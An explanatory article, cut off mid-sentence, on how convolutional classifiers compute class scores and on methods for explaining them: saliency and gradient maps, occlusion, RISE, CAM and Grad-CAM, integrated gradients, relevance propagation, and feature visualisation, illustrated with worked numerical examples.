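# Explaining convolutional image classifiers: highlighted inputs, synthesised feature images, and how much position matters

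## How a convolutional classifier turns filter responses into a class

A convolutional neural network is a learned program that slides small detectors across an input and combines their responses. A convolutional classifier takes in a photograph or a sentence and gives a score to each class on a fixed list, such as dog breeds, or "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Training produces the detectors by adjusting the network's weights, often millions of them, until the scores agree with the labels on a large set of examples. The trained network may classify very well, but its scores come with no explanation.

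Researchers have mainly tried to explain a classifier's decisions by highlighting the pixels or words that activated a detector, or by synthesising an image that shows what the detector responds to. Judging either method requires some knowledge of how the network computes a class from its input, especially of one late step that discards information about where each detector responded.

Computer vision now uses convolutional networks alongside vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter transformer as the flagship of Meta's model family, then trained smaller convolutional networks to imitate it for use on devices with little computing power. Le, Le and Vo (2026) report in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* that lightweight convolutional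 networks dominate on low-power microcontrollers.

### Filters and feature maps

The detector is a *filter*, also called a channel: a small set of learned weights that the network applies at every position of its input. Text is the easier case to start with, because a sentence runs in only one direction. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, replaced each word with a vector, a list of 300 numbers in which words of similar meaning tend to have similar lists. A filter that covers three words therefore has 900 weights. At each stop the network computes a dot product, which means that it multiplies each of the 900 numbers in the window by the weight in the same place and adds up the products. It then adds a constant and passes the total through a simple function:

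c(i) = f(w · x(i) + b)

Here x(i) is the numbers in the window that starts at word i, w is the filter's weights, and b is the constant. The result, c(i), is the filter's *activation* at that position. For f, Kim used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

*A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) illustrates how a filter slides over its input with the sentence "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". A three-word window fits into those nine words at seven positions, so one filter produces seven activations. These activations, kept in order, form the filter's *feature map*. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to "not very good" will respond just as strongly at the end of a review as at the beginning.

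An image filter does the same thing in two directions. A colour photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, so a filter three pixels wide and three high has 27 weights. Lin, Chen and Yan (*Network In Network*, 2013) write the activation of filter k at position (i, j) as max(w(k) · x(i, j), 0), where x(i, j) is the patch of input centred there. This is Kim's formula with the ReLU written explicitly and the constant omitted.

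A 3×3 filter with −1s in its left column, 0s in its middle column and 1s in its right column can detect vertical edges in a greyscale image where black is 0 and white is 1. The dot product is 3 over a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, and 0 over a patch of any uniform shade. Over a patch that is white on the left and black on the right, it is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the filter detects only vertical edges that go from dark to light, left to right.

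*A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) treats a sentence as an image by stacking its word vectors into a table, one row per word. The filter is as wide as the table, so it can only move down. One difference that matters for explanations is that a word by itself means much more to a reader than a single pixel does.

### Stacked layers and the receptive field

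Kim's network has a single layer of filters, but image classifiers stack many. The first layer turns the photograph into a set of feature maps, and the second layer slides its own filters over all the maps together. If the first layer has 64 filters, a three-by-three filter in the second has 576 weights, and it responds to combinations of first-layer responses. Adding more layers in this way lets the network combine parts into wholes. *Zoom In*, an essay on the individual neurons of image networks, gives the example of a car composed from wheels and windows. Most networks also shrink the grid along the way, either by moving a filter more than one cell at a time (the step size is the *stride*) or by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

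An activation deep in the stack consequently depends on much more of the picture than a three-by-three patch. Its *receptive field* is the region of the input that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of that region for a network with a single path from input to output. Each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it, and the whole sum starts from 1:

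r = 1 + Σ (k(l) − 1) · s(1) · … · s(l − 1)

The sum runs over the layers l, where k(l) is the filter width and s denotes the strides. Two layers of three-pixel filters that move one pixel at a time give a receptive field of five pixels. If the first layer's filters move two pixels at a time, the receptive field is seven pixels.

The region of the input that can affect an activation grows large over many layers. Araujo and his co-authors computed widths of 195 pixels for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16, two early image classifiers, and 483 for the deeper ResNet-50. Since input images are commonly 224 pixels across, every activation in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, even one in the corner of the grid, can in principle depend on every pixel of the photograph.

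Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence on a unit follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre of the unit's receptive field, and that the pixels with substantial influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. The centre is therefore a reasonable first guess at where the evidence for an activation lies, though the evidence may lie elsewhere.

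### A hidden layer as a block of numbers

The layers between the input and the class scores are the *hidden* layers. Stack the feature maps of one hidden layer behind each other and they form a block. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, describe it as a cube in which two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the filter. (For a sentence the block is flat, with one axis for position and one for filters.)

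*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of the image classifier GoogLeNet whose last convolutional layer has 1,024 filters. Each filter produces a 14 by 14 grid of activations, so the layer produces 200,704 activations for a single photograph.

The two obvious ways to cut such a block are by position and by filter. A cut at one position contains the responses of all 1,024 filters there, while a cut for one filter contains its 196 responses across all positions, which form a feature map. Olah and colleagues use a photograph of a Labrador retriever, in which GoogLeNet detects a floppy ear, among other things. Adding up all the filters' responses at a position near the dog's head can show that something there mattered, but not whether it was the ear, the snout or the fur. A total over the floppy-ear filter's feature map can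 show that the filter mattered, but it no longer shows where the ear was. Keeping every activation separate preserves both kinds of information but leaves far too many numbers for a person to read.

### Pooling and the class score

The classifier must turn those 200,704 activations into one number per class. Most modern designs begin with *global pooling*, which reduces each feature map to a single number.

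Kim kept the largest activation in each map. His network has 100 filters for windows of three words, 100 for four and 100 for five, so it reduces a sentence of any length to 300 numbers. Lin and colleagues proposed taking the average instead, which they observed "sums out the spatial information". A three-by-three map with a single 9 and eight zeros has the same average as a map of nine 1s, but its maximum is nine times as large. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging rewards a network for finding the full extent of an object, whereas taking the maximum rewards it for finding one part that identifies the object. The choice made little difference to classification. Their GoogLeNet ranked the wrong class first on 35.0% of images with average pooling and 35.6% with maximum pooling.

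A weighted sum completes the calculation. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, slightly adapted, the *class score* is

S(c) = Σ w(c, k) · F(k)

where F(k) is the pooled value of filter k, w(c, k) is the learned weight that connects filter k to class c, and the sum runs over all the filters. Another name for the class score is the logit. A last function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

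Suppose a toy network has three filters, for floppy ears, fur and wheels, with pooled values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1. If the weights for "Labrador" are 1.2, 0.6 and −0.8, the "Labrador" score is 2.4 + 0.9 − 0.08, or 3.22. If the weights for "lorry" are −0.5, −0.3 and 2.0, the "lorry" score is −1.25. With only these two classes, the softmax gives "Labrador" a probability of about 99%.

The weight w(c, k) depends on the class and the filter, but not on position. If the ear response moves from one cell of the last layer to another, F(k) stays the same, and so does the score. Much of the argument that *which* filters fired matters more than *where* they fired starts from this arithmetic. The arithmetic is correct, but two facts limit what follows from it.

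Some networks do not pool globally. AlexNet and VGG, in their original forms, use the older design that Lin and colleagues wanted to replace. They put the last block's responses into one long list and feed it to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each filter at each cell, so moving a response to another cell can change the score.

Pooling also removes less information about position than it appears to. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) pasted small photographs into one square of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify the square. The network ended in global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image, yet it was right 100% of the time on grids of up to seven by seven. This is possible because a filter can learn to respond in only one part of the image, so any response from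 it indicates the location. When the researchers randomly shuffled the order of the pooled values before the final layer, accuracy on the seven-by-seven grid dropped to 21.4%.

Networks are not usually trained to report location, so the result mainly proves that pooled values *can* carry position. But Islam and colleagues report that they could also recover position from networks trained for ordinary tasks. Small movements can also change an ordinary classifier's output. When the team shifted ImageNet photographs at random by up to eight pixels, a standard ResNet-18 predicted the same class 89.5% of the time. The figure would have been close to 100% if pooling had removed all trace of position.

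### What an explanation may be about

Someone who asks why the floppy-ear filter fired may want to know which part of the photograph caused the response, or what the filter responds to in general. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses this distinction to divide the field.

*Attribution* addresses the question about the photograph by assigning each part of the input a share of the responsibility for an output. Drawing these shares over the image produces a *heat map*. *Feature visualisation* addresses the question about the filter by synthesising an image that activates it strongly. It also works for any other *unit*, meaning the part of the network being explained, whether that is a filter, a single neuron (one filter at one position) or a particular mixture of filters.

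Neither a highlighted input nor a synthesised feature image can replace the other. If the highlighting puts a bright patch over a dog's head, the filter could be responding to ears, to brown fur or to the curve where the two meet. A synthesised image full of drooping ears doesn't show whether this photograph contains one, or where.

The word "position" also needs care because it can mean three things. The first is the location of the evidence, such as an ear in the upper left of the photograph. The second is the arrangement of pieces of evidence relative to each other, such as an ear beside the eye and above the jaw. The third is the active cell, the place in a hidden layer's grid where a filter fired.

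Moving the whole dog to the right changes the location of the evidence, and usually which cells are active, but not the arrangement. The active cell's location can also differ from that of the evidence, since a cell in ResNet-50's last layer has a receptive field that covers the entire picture.

Shuffling the cells of the last layer just before average pooling, with all the filters' responses in each cell moved together, does not change any class score, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The scores can still depend on how a dog's parts are arranged, because earlier filters have already responded to patterns such as ears beside eyes, and the activations in the shuffled cells still carry the result. Shuffling tiles of the photograph itself can change the activations before pooling, because filters whose receptive fields crossed the cuts now cover different patches.

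## Highlighting the words or pixels that activated a filter

Highlighting is simplest for text, because a text filter covers a few whole words that a reader already understands. Kim's sentence classifier, for example, has one layer of filters and keeps only each filter's largest activation, so a programmer can find the words that produced that activation by recording which window it came from.

### From a pooled value back to a phrase

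Suppose a three-word filter has learned to respond to praise, and the review is "the plot is thin but the acting is superb". The filter stops at seven windows, with these invented activations:

| Window | Activation |
|---|---|
| the plot is | 0.1 |
| plot is thin | 0 |
| is thin but | 0 |
| thin but the | 0 |
| but the acting | 0.4 |
| the acting is | 0.7 |
| acting is superb | 2.3 |

Max pooling keeps only the filter's highest activation, 2.3, so the explanation for this filter highlights "acting is superb". If the weight from the filter to the class "positive" is 0.8, the phrase adds 0.8 × 2.3, or 1.84, to the class score. This figure is exact because, with a single layer of filters, the activation depends only on the words inside the window.

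Now swap the clauses: "the acting is superb but the plot is thin". The phrase "acting is superb" moves from the seventh window to the second, and its activation is still 2.3 because the filter's weights are the same everywhere. Three windows around the word "but" are new, such as "superb but the". As long as none of them exceeds 2.3, the filter's pooled value and its contribution to the score stay the same. The highlight moves to the other end of the sentence, although nothing about this filter's part in the decision has changed. (Other filters may respond to the new windows, so the review's total score could still shift a little.)

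The highlight also doesn't show what the filter responds to in general. It could be praise for acting, the word "superb" after any two words, or strong adjectives, whether positive or negative. The last is plausible in Kim's network because a filter gives similar activations to similar vectors, and the network starts from word vectors learned from news articles. In those vectors the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good", presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences. When Kim let training on film reviews adjust the vectors, the nearest neighbours of "bad" became "terrible", "horrible" and "lousy".

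### Phrases that count and phrases that merely win

Max pooling complicates this kind of explanation because it makes every filter select a phrase, even in a text that contains nothing the filter responds to strongly. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, call a phrase *deliberate* if it is selected because the filter scores it highly, and *accidental* if it is selected only because every other phrase scored even lower. They trained one-layer networks to classify reviews of films, electronic products and businesses as positive or negative, and looked for a threshold for each filter to separate the two kinds of phrase.

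Jacovi and colleagues first assign each filter to the class for which it has the largest weight. They then compare the filter's pooled values with the network's predictions over many reviews. The *purity* of a threshold is the share of values at or above it for which the network predicted the filter's class. They chose the lowest threshold with a purity of 75%.

Purity measures only correlation, so they also tested the thresholds by intervening. They set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero and ran the film-review classifier again. This removed about 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly. An explanation that highlights every winning phrase would therefore include many phrases the classifier doesn't need. For one filter, the threshold removed 99.99% of the values, so that filter was essentially useless to the classifier.

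Unfiltered highlights can mislead. Jacovi and colleagues ran a favourable review of an electronic product through a small network with ten filters, six of which favour the class "negative". One of those six selected "good protection". Another selected "fits perfectly" and the unknown word before it, and a filter that favours "positive" selected the same three words. Their word scores summed to 0.92 for the negative filter and 4.12 for the positive one. A reader who sees only a highlight over "fits perfectly" can't tell that two filters with opposite effects selected it, or that only one responded strongly.

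Jacovi and colleagues also found that one filter may detect several unrelated families of phrases. This is easy to examine because the dot product makes a phrase's activation a sum with one term per word. They call each word's place in the window a *slot*. For "still working perfect", one filter's slot scores were 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62, for a total of 6.42. Combining the top-scoring word for each slot gives that filter's highest possible score, 9.0, but the result is "saves delight invaluable", a phrase people don't write. Across this network's filters, the best phrases in real reviews scored on average 30% less than the best possible combinations.

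Part of the reason is that different families of phrases rely on different slots. Grouping one filter's above-threshold phrases by their slot scores put 83% in a group that includes "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful", where the last word contributes most. The other 17% begin with word pairs like "go wrong", and those first two words contribute most. The filter pushes the classifier towards "positive", and "go wrong" fits because people reviewing businesses overwhelmingly use it in sentences like "you can't go wrong". A reader who didn't know this would mistake a highlight over "go wrong when" in a positive review for an error.

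A slot can also give a word a negative score, which counts against the phrase. One filter gave "is surprisingly good" a total of 9.42 but "is not good" only 1.70, because "is" and "good" still scored 2.3 and 2.8 but "not" scored −3.4. A phrase with such a low total will usually not be the filter's highest-scoring phrase, so an ordinary highlight would leave out "not" even though it caused the low score. Jacovi and colleagues propose adding such near misses to the explanation, along with the score of each word.

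Even in this transparent case, a good explanation needs the filter's class, threshold and typical phrases as well as the location of the words that activated it most. The experiments all used simple networks and two-class sentiment, and a classifier with many topics might need more filters per decision.

### Following an activation back to the pixels

Tracing is harder in a deep image network, where recording the winning position narrows the search only to a large receptive field.

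Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran the network backwards from a single activation. Their *deconvolution* method first sets every other activation in the layer to zero. It then undoes each layer in turn, in three steps:

1. Where the network kept only the largest value in a small neighbourhood, the method puts the value back in the cell it came from. The forward pass has to record these cells, which Zeiler and Fergus call switches.
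2. It applies the ReLU, which removes negative values.
3. It applies the layer's own filters again, flipped vertically and horizontally, to spread each value over the cells below that fed into it.

The result at the bottom of the network is a faint picture of the structures in this photograph that contributed to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus made such pictures for the nine images that activated each filter most strongly. For one filter in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but comparing the reconstructions revealed that they all showed grass in the background.

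A closely related method uses the *gradient*, a list with one entry for each number in the photograph. Each entry is the rate at which the class score would change if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes the adjustments during training, obtains all the entries in one backward pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify its use by analogy with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels and whose weights therefore show how much each pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it:

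S(c, I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S(c)/∂I at I₀

Each pixel has three colour values and so three entries in w. Simonyan and colleagues draw the largest of the three, ignoring the sign:

M(i, j) = max over colours of |w(i, j, colour)|

If the three entries are −0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the pixel gets a brightness of 0.9. Because the sign is ignored, a pixel looks equally bright whether lightening it would raise or lower the class score. The map also shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the score. For example, a pixel that already has its full effect on the score may have a gradient of zero.

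Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution and the gradient are nearly the same calculation, differing only in how they treat the ReLU. The gradient passes a value back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass, whereas deconvolution passes it back only if the value itself is positive. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives an example with four cells. Their inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the values passed back to them are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. The gradient keeps only the 0.4, while deconvolution also keeps the 1.1, even though that cell's ReLU output was zero. The two methods can therefore produce different images for the same classification.

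Gradient maps tend to look speckled because the gradient varies a lot between nearly identical images. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages the resulting maps. *Saliency Maps* reports that SmoothGrad's inventors suggest about 50 copies, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

### Covering parts of the picture

Zeiler and Fergus also tried a more direct method, *occlusion*. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

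Along with the class probability, they recorded the total activation of the fifth-layer filter that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. In the Pomeranian picture, that filter responded to the dog's face, and the class probability also depended on the face. In a picture of a car, the strongest filter responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a third picture, the strongest filter responded to people's faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on a dog.

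These three cases show that a map of what activated a filter, even the most active filter in the layer, can mark a different place from a map of what the class score depended on, though they are too few to estimate how often this happens. A very active filter may have a weight near zero for the class, and the fully connected layers of an AlexNet-style network such as this one further weaken the link between a filter's activation and the class score.

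RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, replaces the single square with many random masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the photograph, and multiply each with the image, so that some regions go dark. The importance of a pixel λ is the average class probability over the masks M that leave it visible:

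importance(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here f is the classifier's output for the class, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and E is the average. The method needs only the inputs and outputs, so it works even when the classifier's internals are secret. ResNet-50 also gave the label "cow" to a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. They also warn that, in any method that alters the image, the alteration itself can act as evidence for a class. For example, an oval region revealed on a blank canvas may make a classifier answer "balloon".

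### Maps built from the last layer

*Class activation mapping*, or CAM, avoids the trip back to the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer and uses the fact that a sum can be taken in any order. If a network ends in global average pooling, its class score is a weighted sum of averages. Write A(k, i, j) for the activation of filter k in cell (i, j) and Z for the number of cells. Then

S(c) = Σₖ w(c, k) · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ A(k, i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(c, i, j)

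where M(c, i, j) = Σₖ w(c, k) · A(k, i, j)

Zhou and colleagues introduced the heat map M. It is the cell-by-cell sum of the filters' feature maps, each multiplied by its filter's weight for the class.

Take a layer with two filters and a grid of two by two cells. For some class the first filter has weight 1 and the second has weight −0.5:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
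|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map of filter 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map of filter 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Class activation map | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.75 |

The network pools first and gets a class score of 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The map's average is also 0.75, so the cells' contributions add up exactly to the class score, with the top-left cell adding 1 point and the bottom-right cell subtracting 0.25. Moving the 4 to any other cell would give the same total, which matters for the experiments that scramble position.

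Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and lay it over the image. If the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell spans 16 pixels, so the smooth contours of such heat maps come from the enlargement. The same photograph has a different map for each class. In a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

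To check the maps, the team drew a box around the largest region above 20% of each map's maximum and compared it with boxes drawn by people. The team had trained the network without any boxes. Its best version got both the label and the box right for 57.0% of the validation images when allowed five guesses per image. The same network with maximum pooling reached 54.7%, which fits the team's view that average pooling encourages a network to find the whole object. Agreement with the boxes is evidence that the maps fall on objects, but it is weaker evidence of why the network chose a label, because a network may also rely on an object's surroundings.

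CAM works only if the network pools by averaging and then goes straight to the class scores. To use it on VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers and retrain, and the share of images on which the top answer was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction. Their method, whose name stands for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, replaces the learned weight w(c, k) with the average gradient of the class score over the filter's cells:

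α(c, k) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S(c)/∂A(k, i, j)

L(c, i, j) = max(0, Σₖ α(c, k) · A(k, i, j))

In the two-filter example, raising any cell of the first feature map by 1 raises the class score by 0.25, so α is 0.25 for the first filter, and −0.125 for the second. The weighted sum is 1 in the top-left cell and −0.25 in the bottom-right, a quarter of the CAM values. Software rescales the map before display, so the factor of four makes no difference. But taking the maximum with zero removes the −0.25, so the picture no longer shows the evidence against the class, and its cells no longer add up to the score.

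Selvaraju and colleagues delete negative values because they want only features that support the class, and because maps without this step sometimes spread to other objects. To see the evidence against a class, a viewer can reverse the sign of the gradients and repeat the calculation. In the example, this leaves only the bottom-right cell.

In a network with fully connected layers, a filter's activation may raise a class's score in one corner and lower it in another. Averaging the gradients also hides this difference. If the gradients are 1 in half the cells and −1 in the other half, α is 0 and the filter contributes nothing to the map, however much it affected the score.

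Many later methods keep the weighted sum but compute the weights differently. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on this family of maps. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask on the photograph and takes the resulting class score as the filter's weight. Ablation-CAM removes a feature map and measures the effect. LayerCAM keeps the positive gradients at individual cells instead of averaging them, which avoids the cancellation just described. Finer-CAM explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes, since the features that identify an animal as a cat may not identify it as a tabby.

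### Dividing the score among the pixels

CAM divides a score exactly, but only among the coarse cells of the last layer. Two other well-known methods divide it among the input pixels.

*Integrated gradients* compares the photograph x with a neutral *baseline* x′, usually a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, brighten the baseline gradually into the photograph and add up the gradients along the way:

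IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates integrated gradients with the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would attribute nothing to the input. On the path from a baseline of 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline, a property called *completeness*. In practice the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The choice of baseline strongly affects the result. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get zero attribution even if they helped identify the object.

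*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts with the output and hands it down one layer at a time, so that the total stays the same at every layer. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, neuron k passes its relevance R(k) to each of its inputs i in proportion to what that input contributed:

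R(i ← k) = R(k) · a(i)w(i, k) / Σₕ a(h)w(h, k)

Here a is an activation and w a weight. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, the inputs receive relevances of 8 and −2. Bach and colleagues note that conserving the total does not determine a unique answer, and several rules now exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, and another that amplifies positive contributions. Practitioners often choose different rules for different layers, and a different choice produces a different map of the same decision.

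### Which methods people use

Most of these methods are about a decade old, and Grad-CAM is still by far the most common in medical imaging. Of 32 studies in the 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 used Grad-CAM or another member of the CAM family, 5 used LRP, and 4 used integrated gradients or conventional gradient maps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of explanation methods, of which 36 were Grad-CAM. The next most common method, mapping a transformer's attention weights, had 9.

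Many medical classifiers come with no explanation. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanations in only 40 of 213 studies. These figures describe one field, and Grad-CAM may be popular there more for its convenience than for its accuracy, since it needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass and works on almost any convolutional network.

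Researchers have also applied Grad-CAM to vision transformers, which lack ordinary convolutional feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 175 papers that did so. For Grad-CAM, 101 of them cited only versions designed for convolutional networks, and most of the 175 did not explain mathematically how the method transfers. In 135 papers, Grad-CAM only produced pictures after the fact and played no part in any measurement.

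RISE can still be used on systems whose internals are inaccessible, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) presents it as an option for object detectors of this kind. Gradient maps and SmoothGrad are now used largely as baselines for newer methods. For example, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) proposes a substitute for the gradient that softens the ReLU's on-off switching during the backward pass, and compares it with both.

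### What a reader can conclude from a highlight

A bright region contributed to the output according to the method that drew the map, and each method defines contribution differently. In a gradient map, a small change to the bright pixels would change the score a lot. In a RISE map, the class probability was high on average when the bright pixels were visible. In a Grad-CAM map, filters with a positive average gradient were active in the bright cells. Separate tests are needed to check whether each method follows its own rule in a way that depends on the trained network.

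None of these rules shows which property of the highlighted region mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this for a photograph that VGG labelled "tiger cat", where the Grad-CAM map covers the cat but is too coarse to show why the network chose that kind of cat. They therefore multiply the map by a finer one from *guided backpropagation*, which combines the ReLU rules of the gradient and of deconvolution. The product highlights the stripes, pointed ears and eyes. This gives a more detailed location, but a viewer still has to identify the highlighted pixels as stripes and guess whether their colour, spacing or direction mattered.

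Another experiment by the same team shows that knowing which part of an image a classifier uses can leave open which property it relies on. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hair. This is consistent with a classifier that relies on gender, but also with one that relies on age, surgical caps or how closely the photographer framed the head.

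The heat maps gave the researchers a starting point, but they used other evidence to identify gender as the problem. The classifier labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and a count of the training pictures showed that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers then added pictures of male nurses and female doctors, kept the classes the same size, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on the balanced set rose to 90%.

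## Synthesising an image that shows what a filter responds to

The heat maps of the doctor-and-nurse classifier highlighted faces and hair but did not show whether gender, age or a surgical cap mattered. Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, without using a photograph. If the search succeeds, the image looks like whatever the unit responds to.

A gradient map only displays the gradient, whereas this search uses it to alter the image:

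1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds, usually hundreds or thousands.

With a for the activation, x(t) for the image after t rounds and ε for the step size, each round computes

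x(t + 1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t)

Training a network works in much the same way, except that it changes the weights instead of the images. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys the many versions of this search under its older name, *activation maximisation*.

A first-layer filter's weights directly show which patch activates it most. Its activation is a dot product, and among patches of equal overall strength, a copy of the filter gives the largest one. The edge filter with −1s on the left, 0s in the middle and 1s on the right therefore responds most to a patch that is dark on the left, grey in the middle and light on the right. Finding such an image for a deeper unit requires a search, because the image passes through several layers of filters and ReLUs before reaching the unit.

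### From handwritten digits to DeepDream

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. They looked for

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a fixed norm, the search could raise the activation simply by increasing the contrast. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples.

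They trained small, non-convolutional networks on handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and on patches of natural images, 12 pixels square. For each unit they started the search from nine random images, and most of the nine searches ended in roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the response of a unit in the third layer could easily have had many separate peaks. Some of the patterns looked like incomplete digits, and others like corners.

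On patches 20 pixels square, the searches no longer converged on one answer. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the images were so simple. A photograph 224 pixels square has about 125 times as many pixels as one of these patches.

Simonyan and colleagues nevertheless applied the method to a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty on large pixel values and maximised S(c, I) − λ‖I‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The images were recognisable, though each jumbled several aspects of its class.

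The method reached a wide public through *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They turned noise into images of bananas and other objects, which worked only after they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm. Neither the starting noise nor the rule about neighbouring pixels could have supplied the arm, so it must have come from the network's weights. The researchers suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

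They also started from photographs instead of noise and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each round made it look more like one, until a detailed bird appeared. This version became known as DeepDream. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole objects, mostly animals, because the training photographs showed mostly animals. DeepDream gives an impression of how abstract a layer's features are, but it is little help in understanding any one filter, because the result mixes the photograph with the responses of the entire layer.

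### What to maximise

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert list five quantities that the search can maximise:

| Objective | Quantity maximised |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One filter's activation at one position |
| Filter | One filter's activations at all positions |
| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in a layer |
| Class score | The output for a class before the softmax |
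| Class probability | The output for a class after the softmax |

Most of the images were made by maximising the filter objective, which counts activations at every position equally. The search can therefore put the pattern anywhere, and repeating it raises the score, so the finished image often looks like wallpaper.

To synthesise an image for a class, researchers prefer to maximise the class's score rather than its probability. The usual reason, which Simonyan and colleagues gave first, is that a probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. Suppose "Labrador" and "lorry" are the only classes and both have a score of 1, so each has a probability of 50%. If the search removes everything lorry-like from the image and the "lorry" score falls to −3, the probability of "Labrador" rises to 98%, though its own score is still 1 and the image contains no more evidence of a Labrador.

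Another possible reason is that the softmax makes the search harder. Nguyen and colleagues write out the gradient of the probability s(i) of class i, where a(i) is the class score:

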